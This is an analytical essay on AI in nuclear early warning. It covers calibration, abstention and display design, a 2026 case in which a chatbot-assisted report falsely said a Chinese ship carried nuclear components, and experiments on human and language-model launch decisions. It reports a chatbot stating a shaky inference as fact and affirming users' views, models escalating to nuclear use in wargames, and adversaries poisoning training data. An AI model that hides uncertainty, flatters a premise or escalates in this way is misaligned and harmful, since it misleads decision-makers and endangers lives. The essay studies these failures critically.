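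The label also leaves out a difference that should affect what people do. Suppose it makes sense to wake a commander at a 10% chance of a missile and to send bomber crews to their aircraft at 80%. No single cut-off can suit both decisions. Track A justifies waking the commander but not sending the crews, while track B justifies both. A third track, scoring 0.49, is almost identical to A and also justifies waking the commander, but it produces no alert.

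Fusion, the combining of several sources into one assessment, can make a weak case look strong by counting the same evidence more than once. On the calm day in the earlier worked example, one sensor's report raised the chance of any launch to only 0.02%, while three independent reports raised it to 66%. If a satellite reports a launch, a second data feed repeats the report, and an intelligence summary mentions it again, software that treats these as three independent sources will calculate 66% when the right answer is still 0.02%. The Defense Innovation Unit's engine would take in both sensor feeds and intelligence reports, so its designers will have to address this double counting. The unit requires the software to record where its data came from, which would help if the record goes back to the original sensor and not just to the last database.

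Finally, a person or a language model summarises the evidence. An analyst's note might read: "One satellite reports a possible launch. Similar readings last month were solar glare. The track is not yet high enough for radar to see." A shorter version might say: "Satellite reports possible launch, radar confirmation pending." By the next call this could have become "launch detected, awaiting radar". Each version is a fair shortening of the one before, but the last omits both the glare and the word "possible", and "awaiting" implies that confirmation is on its way. People make such cuts, and language models can make them in seconds. Later in 2026, an AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship turned uncertain intelligence into a firm finding. The fixed script that regional American operators read out also has no obvious place to say that a reading might be solar glare.

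### Why a confidence score may mean little

Keeping the original score through all these steps would be an improvement only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. Of all the tracks that a calibrated system scores at 0.90, nine in ten are missiles. There are several reasons to doubt that a warning system's scores would be calibrated when it mattered.

The score that software gives a track depends on the mix of examples it was trained on. Suppose a developer trains it on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and 99 of every 100 tracks with a certain appearance are missiles. The software learns to score them at 0.99. But on a live feed with 1,200 false tracks for every real one, the same appearance means a missile only about 8% of the time. Developers can correct for this if they know the live mix. In a war, the mix can change overnight because there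 are more missiles in the air and probably more fires and explosions on the ground.

The strength of this result also depends on how many real missiles the test included. The filter lost none in 100,000 tracks, but if the trial had the usual ratio of false to real tracks, only about 83 were missiles. A filter that wrongly discards 3.5% of missiles would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a test with no losses. The developers may well have included more real launches than that, but Sodders does not give the number, which readers need to judge how safe the filter is.

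Real missile launches are common enough for software to learn from, but nuclear missile attacks are not, and new weapons are nearly as difficult to train for. Hruby and Miller note that there are few data on hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, or on failures of warning systems. Developers therefore have to use simulations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safeguarding skies* describes a program that generates large numbers of artificial missile radar signatures, which engineers use to train and test software that identifies objects. The program constrains the signatures with physics, which should keep them realistic. But physics does not determine how an enemy would plan an attack, and if engineers train and test the software on the same simulator, a good result mainly shows that it has learned to identify the simulator's signatures.

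The alarm of November 1979 would have been an especially bad case for software trained on simulated attacks, because the false data came from a simulation. A classifier trained on similar simulations would probably have rated it as very likely to be an attack.

A machine-learning classifier can misclassify unfamiliar events even when the data are real. If it has only two categories, it must assign every event to one of them, possibly with high confidence, so it can fail as the Russian computer did with the Norwegian rocket. Northrop plans to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear. This is sensible, but the data for each weapon will always come after its first launch. An enemy would also deliberately try to do something unfamiliar. Hruby and Miller warn that an adversary could tamper with the training data or design signals that fool the software.

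The Defense Innovation Unit's call for proposals reflects some of these problems. Bidders must provide confidence scores, but the call does not require the scores to be calibrated. Bidders must also deliver "high-confidence notifications" from degraded data, although poor data are usually a reason to report lower confidence. The unit requires documents that let the government evaluate the models and their training data, but it lists the ability to validate performance on realistic test cases as a desirable feature rather than a requirement.

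### Designs that keep the doubt visible

Developers can test calibration by grouping past tracks by score and counting how many in each group were missiles. This works for ordinary launches, which staff can later confirm, but not for large attacks, because there are no comparable past events. An honest display would show this limit when 50 tracks appear at once, perhaps with a note such as "score based on 4,000 single launches; no comparable events". An officer could read the note in a few seconds, but would not have a score to rely on.

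Abstention means letting the software return "undetermined" and pass the case to a person. How often it should do so depends on the cost of each outcome. As before, let F be the loss from acting on a false warning and M the loss from ignoring a true one, though the action here is only sending an alert up the chain. Let R be the cost of having a person examine the track, and assume that the person gets it right. If p is the probability of a missile, the software should refer the case whenever p lies between

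R / M and 1 − R / F

If the penalty is 100 for missing a missile, 10 for a false alert and 1 for referring a track to a person, the software should dismiss tracks whose probability of being a missile is below 0.01, issue alerts for those above 0.90, and refer the rest. It would refer track A, at 0.51, and issue an alert for track B, at 0.99, without referral.

R, the penalty for a referral, rises in a crisis, when officers are busy and each minute matters more. If R is 5, the referral range shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.50, and track A now produces an automatic alert. Above an R of about 9, the range disappears and the software decides everything. A system that balances these penalties correctly would therefore stop consulting people when the tracks were strangest. Designers could prevent this by fixing a minimum range in advance, but they would then need enough staff to handle the referrals,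 and no number of staff would be enough for a five-minute flight.

A display could also set competing explanations next to each other. For the Norwegian rocket it might have looked like this:

| Explanation | For | Against or missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident fired to blind the radars | Speed and position match | No second missile; no crisis | Watch for more launches |
| Research rocket | Launch from a civilian range; Norway's notice | Bigger than any earlier rocket there | Telephone Norway |
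| Sensor or computer fault | Such faults have happened | Other systems reportedly saw it too | Check each sensor separately |

The last column is the most useful because it gives the officer something to do besides believe or disbelieve. The table deliberately omits percentages because any figure for "Trident" would depend mostly on someone's guess about American intentions. However, the table may leave out the true explanation, and an officer who reads three possibilities may not think of a fourth. Reading it also takes perhaps half a minute, a quarter of the time an operator has.

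Showing the sources separately would protect against double counting. The officer would see that the infrared satellite has detected a launch, that the radar is working but cannot yet detect objects at that height, and that the intelligence summary repeats the satellite report. Separate display would also preserve dual phenomenology, which a single combined score can hide, but it would lose some of the speed and simplicity that made fusion attractive.

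Operators should also be able to see that tracks have been discarded. Showing every one would bring back the clutter, but a small counter reading "ten weak tracks hidden in this area in the last five minutes" would have been enough in the earlier example. Staff could also check the filter later, away from the pressure of a shift. If they reviewed rejected tracks at random, they would need to check about 30,000 without finding a missile to be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 10,000 was a missile. At 5,200 rejected tracks a month, that means reviewing every one for about six months. It would be much quicker to take launches that radars or announcements had confirmed and check whether the filter had rejected any.

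### Whether such displays improve decisions

There is little public evidence on whether any of these designs would help a missile-warning crew. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that AI systems transparent enough for early warning did not yet exist, nor did the protocols for testing them. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Washington non-profit that also published Hruby and Miller's paper, released *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which said that governments still had only a limited understanding of the risks. It also expressed doubt that human control means much if people depend on AI assessments just to keep up.

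Experiments on more ordinary tasks give mixed results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model. Showing the model's confidence led people to follow its predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low. But their final answers were no more accurate, apparently because they had no useful information beyond what the model already used.

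Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs meant to make people think harder by having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or wait for it. These designs somewhat reduced automation bias (the habit of accepting wrong advice), and did so more than simple explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

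Few of these volunteers had much at stake, and none was deciding whether to report a nuclear attack, so the results may not carry over to a warning centre. The income experiment is still a useful guide to where a display might help. Warning officers often have information the software lacks, such as that engineers were working on a satellite that morning or that a similar reading last week was glare. A display that shows the software's uncertainty gives them a reason to use that information when judging whether a missile exists. They usually have no private knowledge of whether anyone meant to fire it, and a better display can only help them identify whom to telephone.

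## The false AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst had used a chatbot to help produce an intelligence report, which wrongly stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

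The report was about a ship's cargo, and the US Navy could have followed the ship for days. The episode involved no missile launch and no early-warning alarm. But an uncertain judgement about a nuclear matter became an unqualified statement before it reached the people who had to act on it. A report of a possible launch can lose its caveats in the same way, with much less time for anyone to notice.

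### What CNN reported

The report was based on information about the ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this information. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (mostly intercepted communications) and produced the answer that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

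Commanders made plans to intercept the ship. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that it had been produced with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The operation did not go ahead.

CNN's evidence is stronger for some parts of this story than for others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints enough of the original article to show how many people vouched for each claim. The last claim below comes from Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

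| Claim | CNN's unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in American intelligence | One |

The same person said both of the phrases that most headlines repeated, though The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two people. The four people who described the interception plans may not be independent witnesses, since they could all have read the same internal account of what went wrong.

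### What remains unconfirmed

Other outlets' accounts of the episode are based on CNN's. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. Without those facts, outsiders cannot judge how bad the mistake was. The chatbot may have invented a threat from harmless cargo such as furniture, or overstated a suspicion that an analyst might reasonably have had about cargo such as vacuum pumps, which can be used in both uranium enrichment plants and food factories. "Entirely false" suggests the first, but it is one person's description.

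Which chatbot the analyst used is also unknown. It may have been a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times. If so, the choice probably made little difference to the answer's accuracy. It matters more for how the chatbot obtained signals intelligence. In the Indian Express version, the analyst fed in the classified material. Most other accounts mention only that the chatbot combined it with open sources, so the system may have had its own access to government databases. A public chatbot would have had the intercepts only if the analyst had pasted them in, a serious security breach, so a tool on a government network seems more likely.

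The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that the analyst used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, but says this isn't clear. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promoted the platform as a way to "conduct deep research" and "format documents", which are roughly the two jobs the analyst gave to AI. This is weak evidence that the analyst used GenAI.mil, since almost any chatbot can do both.

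Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. A defence official later told The Daily Beast, for its article *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and that it remained committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". This reply is not evidence for or against CNN's story, because a department with a policy of silence would have answered the same way in either case.

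Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the senators wanted inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate the episode and to publish more of their findings. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may know more than he can write in a public letter. But the letter cites "a public report" and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", so it does not corroborate CNN's report.

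Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia mentioned the ship in a letter to President Trump that was mainly about the president's own use of chatbots. They asked for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

Some of the press coverage also left out the uncertainty. CNN had written about components of a nuclear weapons programme, but the subheading of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* referred to "nuclear arms on board". The New Republic wrote that the report almost started World War III.

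### Where the doubt was lost

A manifest is poor evidence of what cargo is for. It gives the shipper's description, and many goods used in a nuclear programme, such as pumps, steel tubing and carbon fibre, also have ordinary uses. An analyst has to infer the purpose from the buyer, the ship's destination and what people have said about the shipment.

Suppose that one in 1,000 shipments of such goods is really for a nuclear weapons programme, and that the intercepts are 50 times more likely if this shipment is one of them than if it isn't. There is then about a 5% chance that the cargo is for a weapons programme. That would justify following the ship and finding out more, but not writing that it "is" carrying nuclear components.

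According to CNN, the chatbot made the identification, though it may have attached a caveat that the analyst then dropped. The wording of the question could also have mattered. An analyst working in a war about Iran's nuclear ambitions might well have asked whether the cargo could be nuclear, which would have made a yes more likely. *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, written by three former intelligence officers for The Cipher Brief, compares chatbots to a human source who fills gaps with plausible inference because he has learned what his handlers want to hear. It cites a study of 11 leading models that found they commonly affirmed a user's view even when it was wrong. It also says that AI never admits to being unsure, which is an exaggeration, since chatbots often do when asked.

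Mixing the sources may have hidden how weak the inference was. Perhaps neither the open sources nor the signals intelligence indicated on its own that the cargo was nuclear, and only the chatbot, by combining them, reached that conclusion. The finding would then have had no independent confirmation. But an officer who reads that a finding draws on both kinds of evidence may assume that they agree, as infrared and radar do in missile warning.

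The second use of AI made the answer look like checked intelligence. According to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to treating reports in the standard format as reliable. They have some reason to, because an analyst has normally weighed the sources for such a report. Reformatting an answer can therefore make readers trust it more even if the wording stays the same. NORAD's line-check messages had caused similar trouble in June 1980 because they looked like real attack warnings. If the AI also tightened the prose, it may have cut any remaining qualifiers, such as "possibly" or "consistent with". Nobody outside the government has seen the drafts, so the loss of qualifiers is more of an inference than the effect of the format.

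After that, the people planning the operation were probably relying on the report rather than the manifest. A pilot told to support a boarding has no reason to ask how anyone knows what is in the hold. The more people visibly acted on the report, the more it must have seemed that somebody had verified it.

### What caught the error

Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is not public how officials found the mistake. Presumably somebody asked the analyst what the finding was based on, or went back to the manifest. Either would have checked where the claim came from, much as checking direct sensor data exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

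Officials could have checked the ship report much sooner than they did. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, and a commander can usually postpone a boarding while someone reads the file. A president warned of a missile attack would have about seven minutes. It is therefore not very reassuring that officials checked the report only when aircraft were already flying, and that apparently nothing in the process made them check it earlier.

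A boarding is also easier to recover from than a launch. If the team had gone aboard and found nothing nuclear, the mistake would have come to light within hours, though the diplomatic damage would have been serious. In a similar case in 1993, the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting.

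"Almost started a war" may therefore overstate the danger. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) goes further and writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead and turn violent, and the violence to escalate into a war with China and then a nuclear exchange. Each step is possible, and an armed boarding in the middle of a war is more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port. But a serious crisis with Beijing still seems much more likely than a war.

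### The tool or the missing checks

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't brief colleagues on the uncertainty in the data, or even ask where the data came from. In her view, AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment", while the analyst can see much less about the sources.

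Earlier intelligence failures support the first half of her argument. The *Yinhe* accusation and the assessment before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction were both wrong without any help from AI. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* says that American agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the Iraq failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001. These standards are meant to make analysts show their work and be open about uncertainty. An analyst who followed them would have had to explain why a line in a manifest pointed to a nuclear programme. It is not known whether anyone applied them to the ship report.

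The second half, that AI makes the problem worse, is harder to prove from one case, but there are good reasons to believe it. Before chatbots, careless work was often badly written, so a reviewer could take a muddled paragraph as a sign of muddled thinking. A chatbot can turn equally careless work into a fluent report in the correct format, and the reviewer no longer gets that warning.

AI also changes the number of reports. Suppose an analyst used to write ten reports a month, of which 2% contained a serious error, and now writes 40 with AI, of which 1% do. The error rate has halved, but the number of bad reports has doubled, from one every five months to two. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they can also give each report only a quarter as much attention. According to Ynetnews, veteran officials told CNN that they saw pressure to produce intelligence faster, and that younger analysts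 used to the tools might trust them too readily. Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but automation bias would mean that the analyst overlooked signs of a mistake, and nobody has reported what the analyst saw or thought.

The chatbot caused the false identification, if CNN is right, but the missing checks were more to blame for the aircraft's involvement. A single unverified report about a nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship should not have got that far, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Banning chatbots would have prevented this error. Requiring someone other than the author to open the original source before an operation begins would probably have prevented it too, and would also catch mistakes that people make on their own.

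The military had no common rule of this kind for AI. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and safety standards, with no single set of rules for verifying the output. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, published by The Cipher Brief, reported that CIA analysts were still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI-assisted findings. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aimed to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. The department's leaders chose to hand out the tools before agreeing how to check them, so it would be unfair to put all the blame on one analyst.

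A rule about checking sources would not be enough by itself, because doubts also have to reach the person who gives the order. The senators' letter cites the ship case alongside an American missile strike in February on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found two main failures: officials missed a note in which an intelligence analyst had already identified the site as a school, and the military's systems did not share data with each other.

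## Experiments on people and language models facing a nuclear warning

Doubt about a warning matters only if the person giving the order acts on it. Real cases offer little evidence of how leaders would act on such doubt, because officers resolved most of the known alarms before any leader had to decide. Researchers have therefore put volunteers and, more recently, language models in the leader's place. In most of these experiments, researchers tell the subjects that an attack is under way or that a war has begun, then study what they do next. Very few experiments test whether the subjects can tell an attack from an accident.

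### The Nuclear Biscuit

The Nuclear Biscuit is a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries an American president's authentication codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, built it with Moritz Kütt of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with them on the project.

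*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual reality simulation in which the participant plays the US president. An alarm sounds, a military officer leads the participant to a secure room, and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes. Sensors have detected 299 missiles flying from Russia towards the American mainland, according to *15 minutes to save the world* (Borger, 2021). If the president does nothing before the clock runs out, the United States may lose its land-based missiles.

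In IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the president has three attack options, which would kill between five and 45 million people. Sirens wail and advisers talk urgently, but nobody can say whether a cyber attack or a technical error caused the warning.

Fifteen minutes is about twice what Blair's timetable leaves a president after the briefing on options. But the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner (Riles, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*) mention seven minutes to decide. That may be what remains of the 15 after the simulated briefing.

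The reported results conflict. Press accounts report that 90% of the 79 participants chose a counter-strike, while Riles writes that two-thirds launched. According to Virtual Uncle's *You have full control of the United States' arsenal of nuclear weaponry*, Kütt told the Guardian that most people picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". His remark fits the higher figure better, since a third of the participants is more than "very few".

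The two figures may describe different groups. The project consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations, according to a seminar abstract from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, and many other people have tried the simulation at demonstrations. The abstract gives no counts. Weiner and Kütt expected results in 2024 but do not appear to have published a paper that settles the question. They deposited transcripts of the sessions and the interviews afterwards with an American data archive as *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), with release delayed until December 2025. Unless somebody publishes a count from those files, the safest summary is that a clear majority launched.

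### What participants made of the doubt

Participants noticed that the warning might be wrong. Weiner said they felt uncertain and "wished they knew more", but felt pressure to decide anyway. Some seem to have picked an option mainly to end the experience, according to Futurism's *Princeton Researchers Create Terrifying VR Simulation of Nuke Attack*. Riles reports that people often escalated even after hearing that the alarm might be false. So telling a leader about the doubt may not be enough if the procedure gives them no way to act on it.

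Weiner and Kütt conclude that a real president may not meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making. They may be right, but a high launch rate does not show this without knowing how likely participants thought an attack was. If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as a missed attack, launching is rational only when the participant thinks an attack is more than about 91% likely. It would be a mistake for someone who thought an attack was 60% likely, but not for someone who thought it was 99% likely.

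Participants also had fair reasons to believe the warning. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed the false alarms before anyone contacted the president. An alarm that does reach the president has usually passed their checks, and participants could reasonably have assumed that this one had. The number of missiles also made an accidental launch very unlikely, but it did not rule out a computer fault, since the false alarm of November 1979 showed about 1,400 missiles.

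The case against launching rests more on how little the United States would have lost by waiting, since its submarines could still retaliate. Riles says that under pressure participants fell back on learned language and institutional habits, and protected military assets ahead of human survival. If that mainly explains their choices, they may have judged the warning sensibly but valued the silos too highly. Displaying uncertainty better would do little to correct that mistake. The interviews might show how common it was.

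Global Zero, which campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons, helped to design and pay for the simulation. The clock, the sirens and a menu made up of attacks probably push people towards launching, but according to Blair, the real procedure does too.

The simulation involves 299 incoming missiles, so we can learn almost nothing from it about accidents. A version with one missile, as in Norway in 1995 or Pakistan in 2022, would remove the best evidence that the launch was deliberate and most of the reason to decide quickly.

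### Putting "no launch" on the menu

A president can always decline to launch, but advisers might not list this among the options. Weiner ran a survey experiment to test whether listing it would change what people chose. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people chose not to launch when the survey explicitly told them they could. Those who switched would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that they had wanted to refuse all along but lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option they had not been shown.

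The size of the effect is not public. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, write that "many" people choose "no launch" when that option is explicit, and that "most" choose some form of retaliation when it is absent. They give neither percentages nor the number of participants, and list the study as a manuscript by Weiner, Slovic, Kütt and two others. "Many" could mean 15% or 60%, and a reform that prevented one launch in seven would be worth much less than one that prevented most of them.

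If respondents to the shorter survey had to tick one of the listed strikes to continue, some may have ticked the smallest because the form gave them no way to refuse. Their answers would then reflect a flaw in the form and be weak evidence about their presence of mind. A president can interrupt the briefing. However, participants in the virtual-reality version could apparently refuse too, and few did.

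Weiner recommends that every briefing present "no launch" as prominently as the strikes. This recommendation is easier to defend than the explanation, because it would take almost no effort to follow and should help whether a president has forgotten the option or assumes that the advisers have ruled it out.

### What a larger study found about menus

In a related study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults online in the autumn of 2024. Respondents read a mock news article in which Iran attacks the United States, and the United States is expected to win the resulting ground war but lose some troops. They could choose to continue the ground war or end it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Half were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half were told it would kill two million.

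Later in the survey, everyone saw the same three options: the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger one. The percentages below exclude a few hundred people who saw a variant in which the strike saved only some of the troops.

| First choice offered | Chose a strike at first | Chose a strike from all three options |
|---|---|---|
| Ground war or 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% (28.2% smaller, 4.0% larger) |
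| Ground war or two million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% (34.9% smaller, 5.1% larger) |

In the second group, 169 people who had rejected a strike that would kill two million then accepted one that would kill 100,000. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain". Adding a less deadly option thus made nuclear use more acceptable.

Scientific American calls this the decoy effect, in which shoppers find a product more attractive when it is shown with a worse one. Slovic and colleagues are more cautious about the term. A decoy is an inferior option added to the menu. The first group got one when the larger strike was added, but total support for a nuclear strike rose only from 31.6% to 32.2%, and support for the smaller strike fell. The increase in the second group came from adding a less deadly option, and some people may simply have thought that 100,000 deaths were justified but two million were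 not.

The final column of the table shows that 40.0% of one group and 32.2% of the other chose a strike, although both ended with the same options and information. With more than 1,200 people in each group, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The groups differed only in which strike they had seen first. An adviser who opens a briefing with the largest attack could therefore make a smaller one more acceptable without intending to.

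Slovic and colleagues also report that the new option changed 37.4% of choices in the second group. This figure makes people seem more erratic than they were. Well over half of those who changed (259 people) switched from the strike that would kill two million to the one that would kill 100,000, as anyone who wanted a nuclear strike and preferred fewer deaths should have done.

Support for the smaller strike also rose with the number of American troops at risk, from 13.8% when the article did not mention deaths to 50% when it projected 40,000. When it projected only 100 deaths, more than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike of either size. People with more punitive views on domestic questions, such as the death penalty, were much more willing to choose a nuclear strike. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose one, but the gap nearly disappeared among people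 with equally punitive views.

Post, Slovic and McDermott, in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, add that highly punitive people who compared the two bombs were 25 times as likely to choose the smaller strike as people with neither trait. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because people chose a strike before the survey asked how much the comparison had mattered, and some were probably justifying their choice.

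Respondents in this study always had a non-nuclear option, and roughly a third still chose a nuclear strike, so offering an alternative does not guarantee restraint. But none of them had to interpret a warning. They knew who had attacked, that the attack was deliberate and how many people each choice would kill, and they were under no time pressure. The results help to explain how a president might choose from a list of options after deciding that a warning was genuine.

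Post, Slovic and McDermott also asked people how they would feel after a serious military escalation against them. In a military sample, 89% expected to feel high levels of anger and 29% high levels of fear. Earlier research links anger with lower estimates of risk and riskier choices, and fear with higher estimates and more cautious choices. People often predict their own feelings badly, but if these predictions are right, an officer who assumes that a launch was deliberate may become angry and then underestimate the risk of responding, before anyone has established that it was.

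Post, Slovic and McDermott argue that presidents and generals have the same kind of brain as everyone else, so expertise does not make them immune. But Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world* reports that Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, rejected the idea of going from laboratory studies to "advice on the fate of the world". He was responding to other work, including an experiment in which people pretended to be merchants buying unidentified fruit. The nuclear surveys are closer to the subject, but their respondents were still ordinary adults paid a modest sum to answer questions.

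### When a machine gives the advice

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's wrong advice, which in missile warning could turn a false track into an alarm. It can also lead them to overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it, which could leave a real missile unreported.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment in a military setting, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change it.

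People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected how readily people switched.

This suggests that a short course on a new warning tool could make things worse, by teaching officers enough to trust it but too little to know when it fails. However, this is an inference from differences between members of the public, since Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone and measure the change. Warning officers also do the same job every day and learn which readings tend to be wrong. Petrov is a good example of how detailed knowledge of a system can help, but few officers have spent their careers adjusting the software they use.

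Studies of professionals give little reason to expect training to remove the problem. In 1998 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with two colleagues, reported an experiment with airline pilots in a flight simulator. At one point the automated system warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. Telling the pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, though those who said they felt responsible for it checked the automation more often.

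The false engine fire resembles an alarm from one type of sensor that another type does not support. The pilots had a second source of evidence but did not use it. If warning officers behaved the same way, dual phenomenology would give less protection than it appears to.

Real weapons crews have made errors in both directions. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence unit shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little training in spotting false alarms.

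In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, who were already fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an attack, reported that it was descending towards them. Trusting the computer on that point would have helped, so teaching officers to distrust their equipment is not a solution either.

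Automation bias also makes a human check less informative, though the check looks the same. Suppose an officer passes on 98% of the real missiles that the software reports and stops 80% of its false reports. The officer's confirmation then multiplies the odds that the missile is real by 4.9 (0.98 divided by 0.20). If the officer instead defers to the software and stops only 20% of its false reports, confirmation multiplies the odds by about 1.2 (0.98 divided by 0.80). A general on the conference call hears "the operator confirms" in both cases and may count it as a second opinion.

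An experiment that combined a nuclear crisis with machine advice would be more useful than any of these studies alone. The European Leadership Network, a policy organisation, has taken a step towards this. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop that used a prototype simulation of a crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The participants were members of the network's younger branch, including military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Such a workshop can identify ways in which human and machine errors might combine, but measuring how often they do would take a controlled experiment with many more people.

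### Language models as leaders

Language models are easy to test because a researcher can run the same simulated crisis hundreds of times. The results have been alarming, but most of the simulations have tested how models bargain and fight, and only incidentally how they handle a report that may be false.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which is intended for the battlefield rather than for enemy cities. Attacks amounting to full strategic nuclear war were rare. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to back down, and no model chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw.

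The 95% figure is 20 games out of 21. Even if the games were independent, so small a sample would be compatible with a true rate of about 76%. That would still be very high, but it applies only to three models in one game design. A contest between two rivals also encourages moves that an adviser to a real government might never suggest.

Some of Weiner's survey respondents chose the peaceful option once it was on the list. Payne's models, by contrast, sometimes reduced the level of violence but never conceded. Offering a model a restrained option may therefore not be enough to make the model choose it.

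Payne's game included accidents, and in 86% of the games an action turned out more severe than the model had intended. The rival leader then had to judge whether the action was deliberate, much as Pakistan's officers did in 2022. It would be useful to know how often the rival considered an accident before responding, but the headline results do not include this. Accidents were also far more common than in real life, so a rival who understood the rules should have been unusually ready to suspect one. If models escalated anyway, that would reflect worse on their judgement than the number of nuclear weapons they used.

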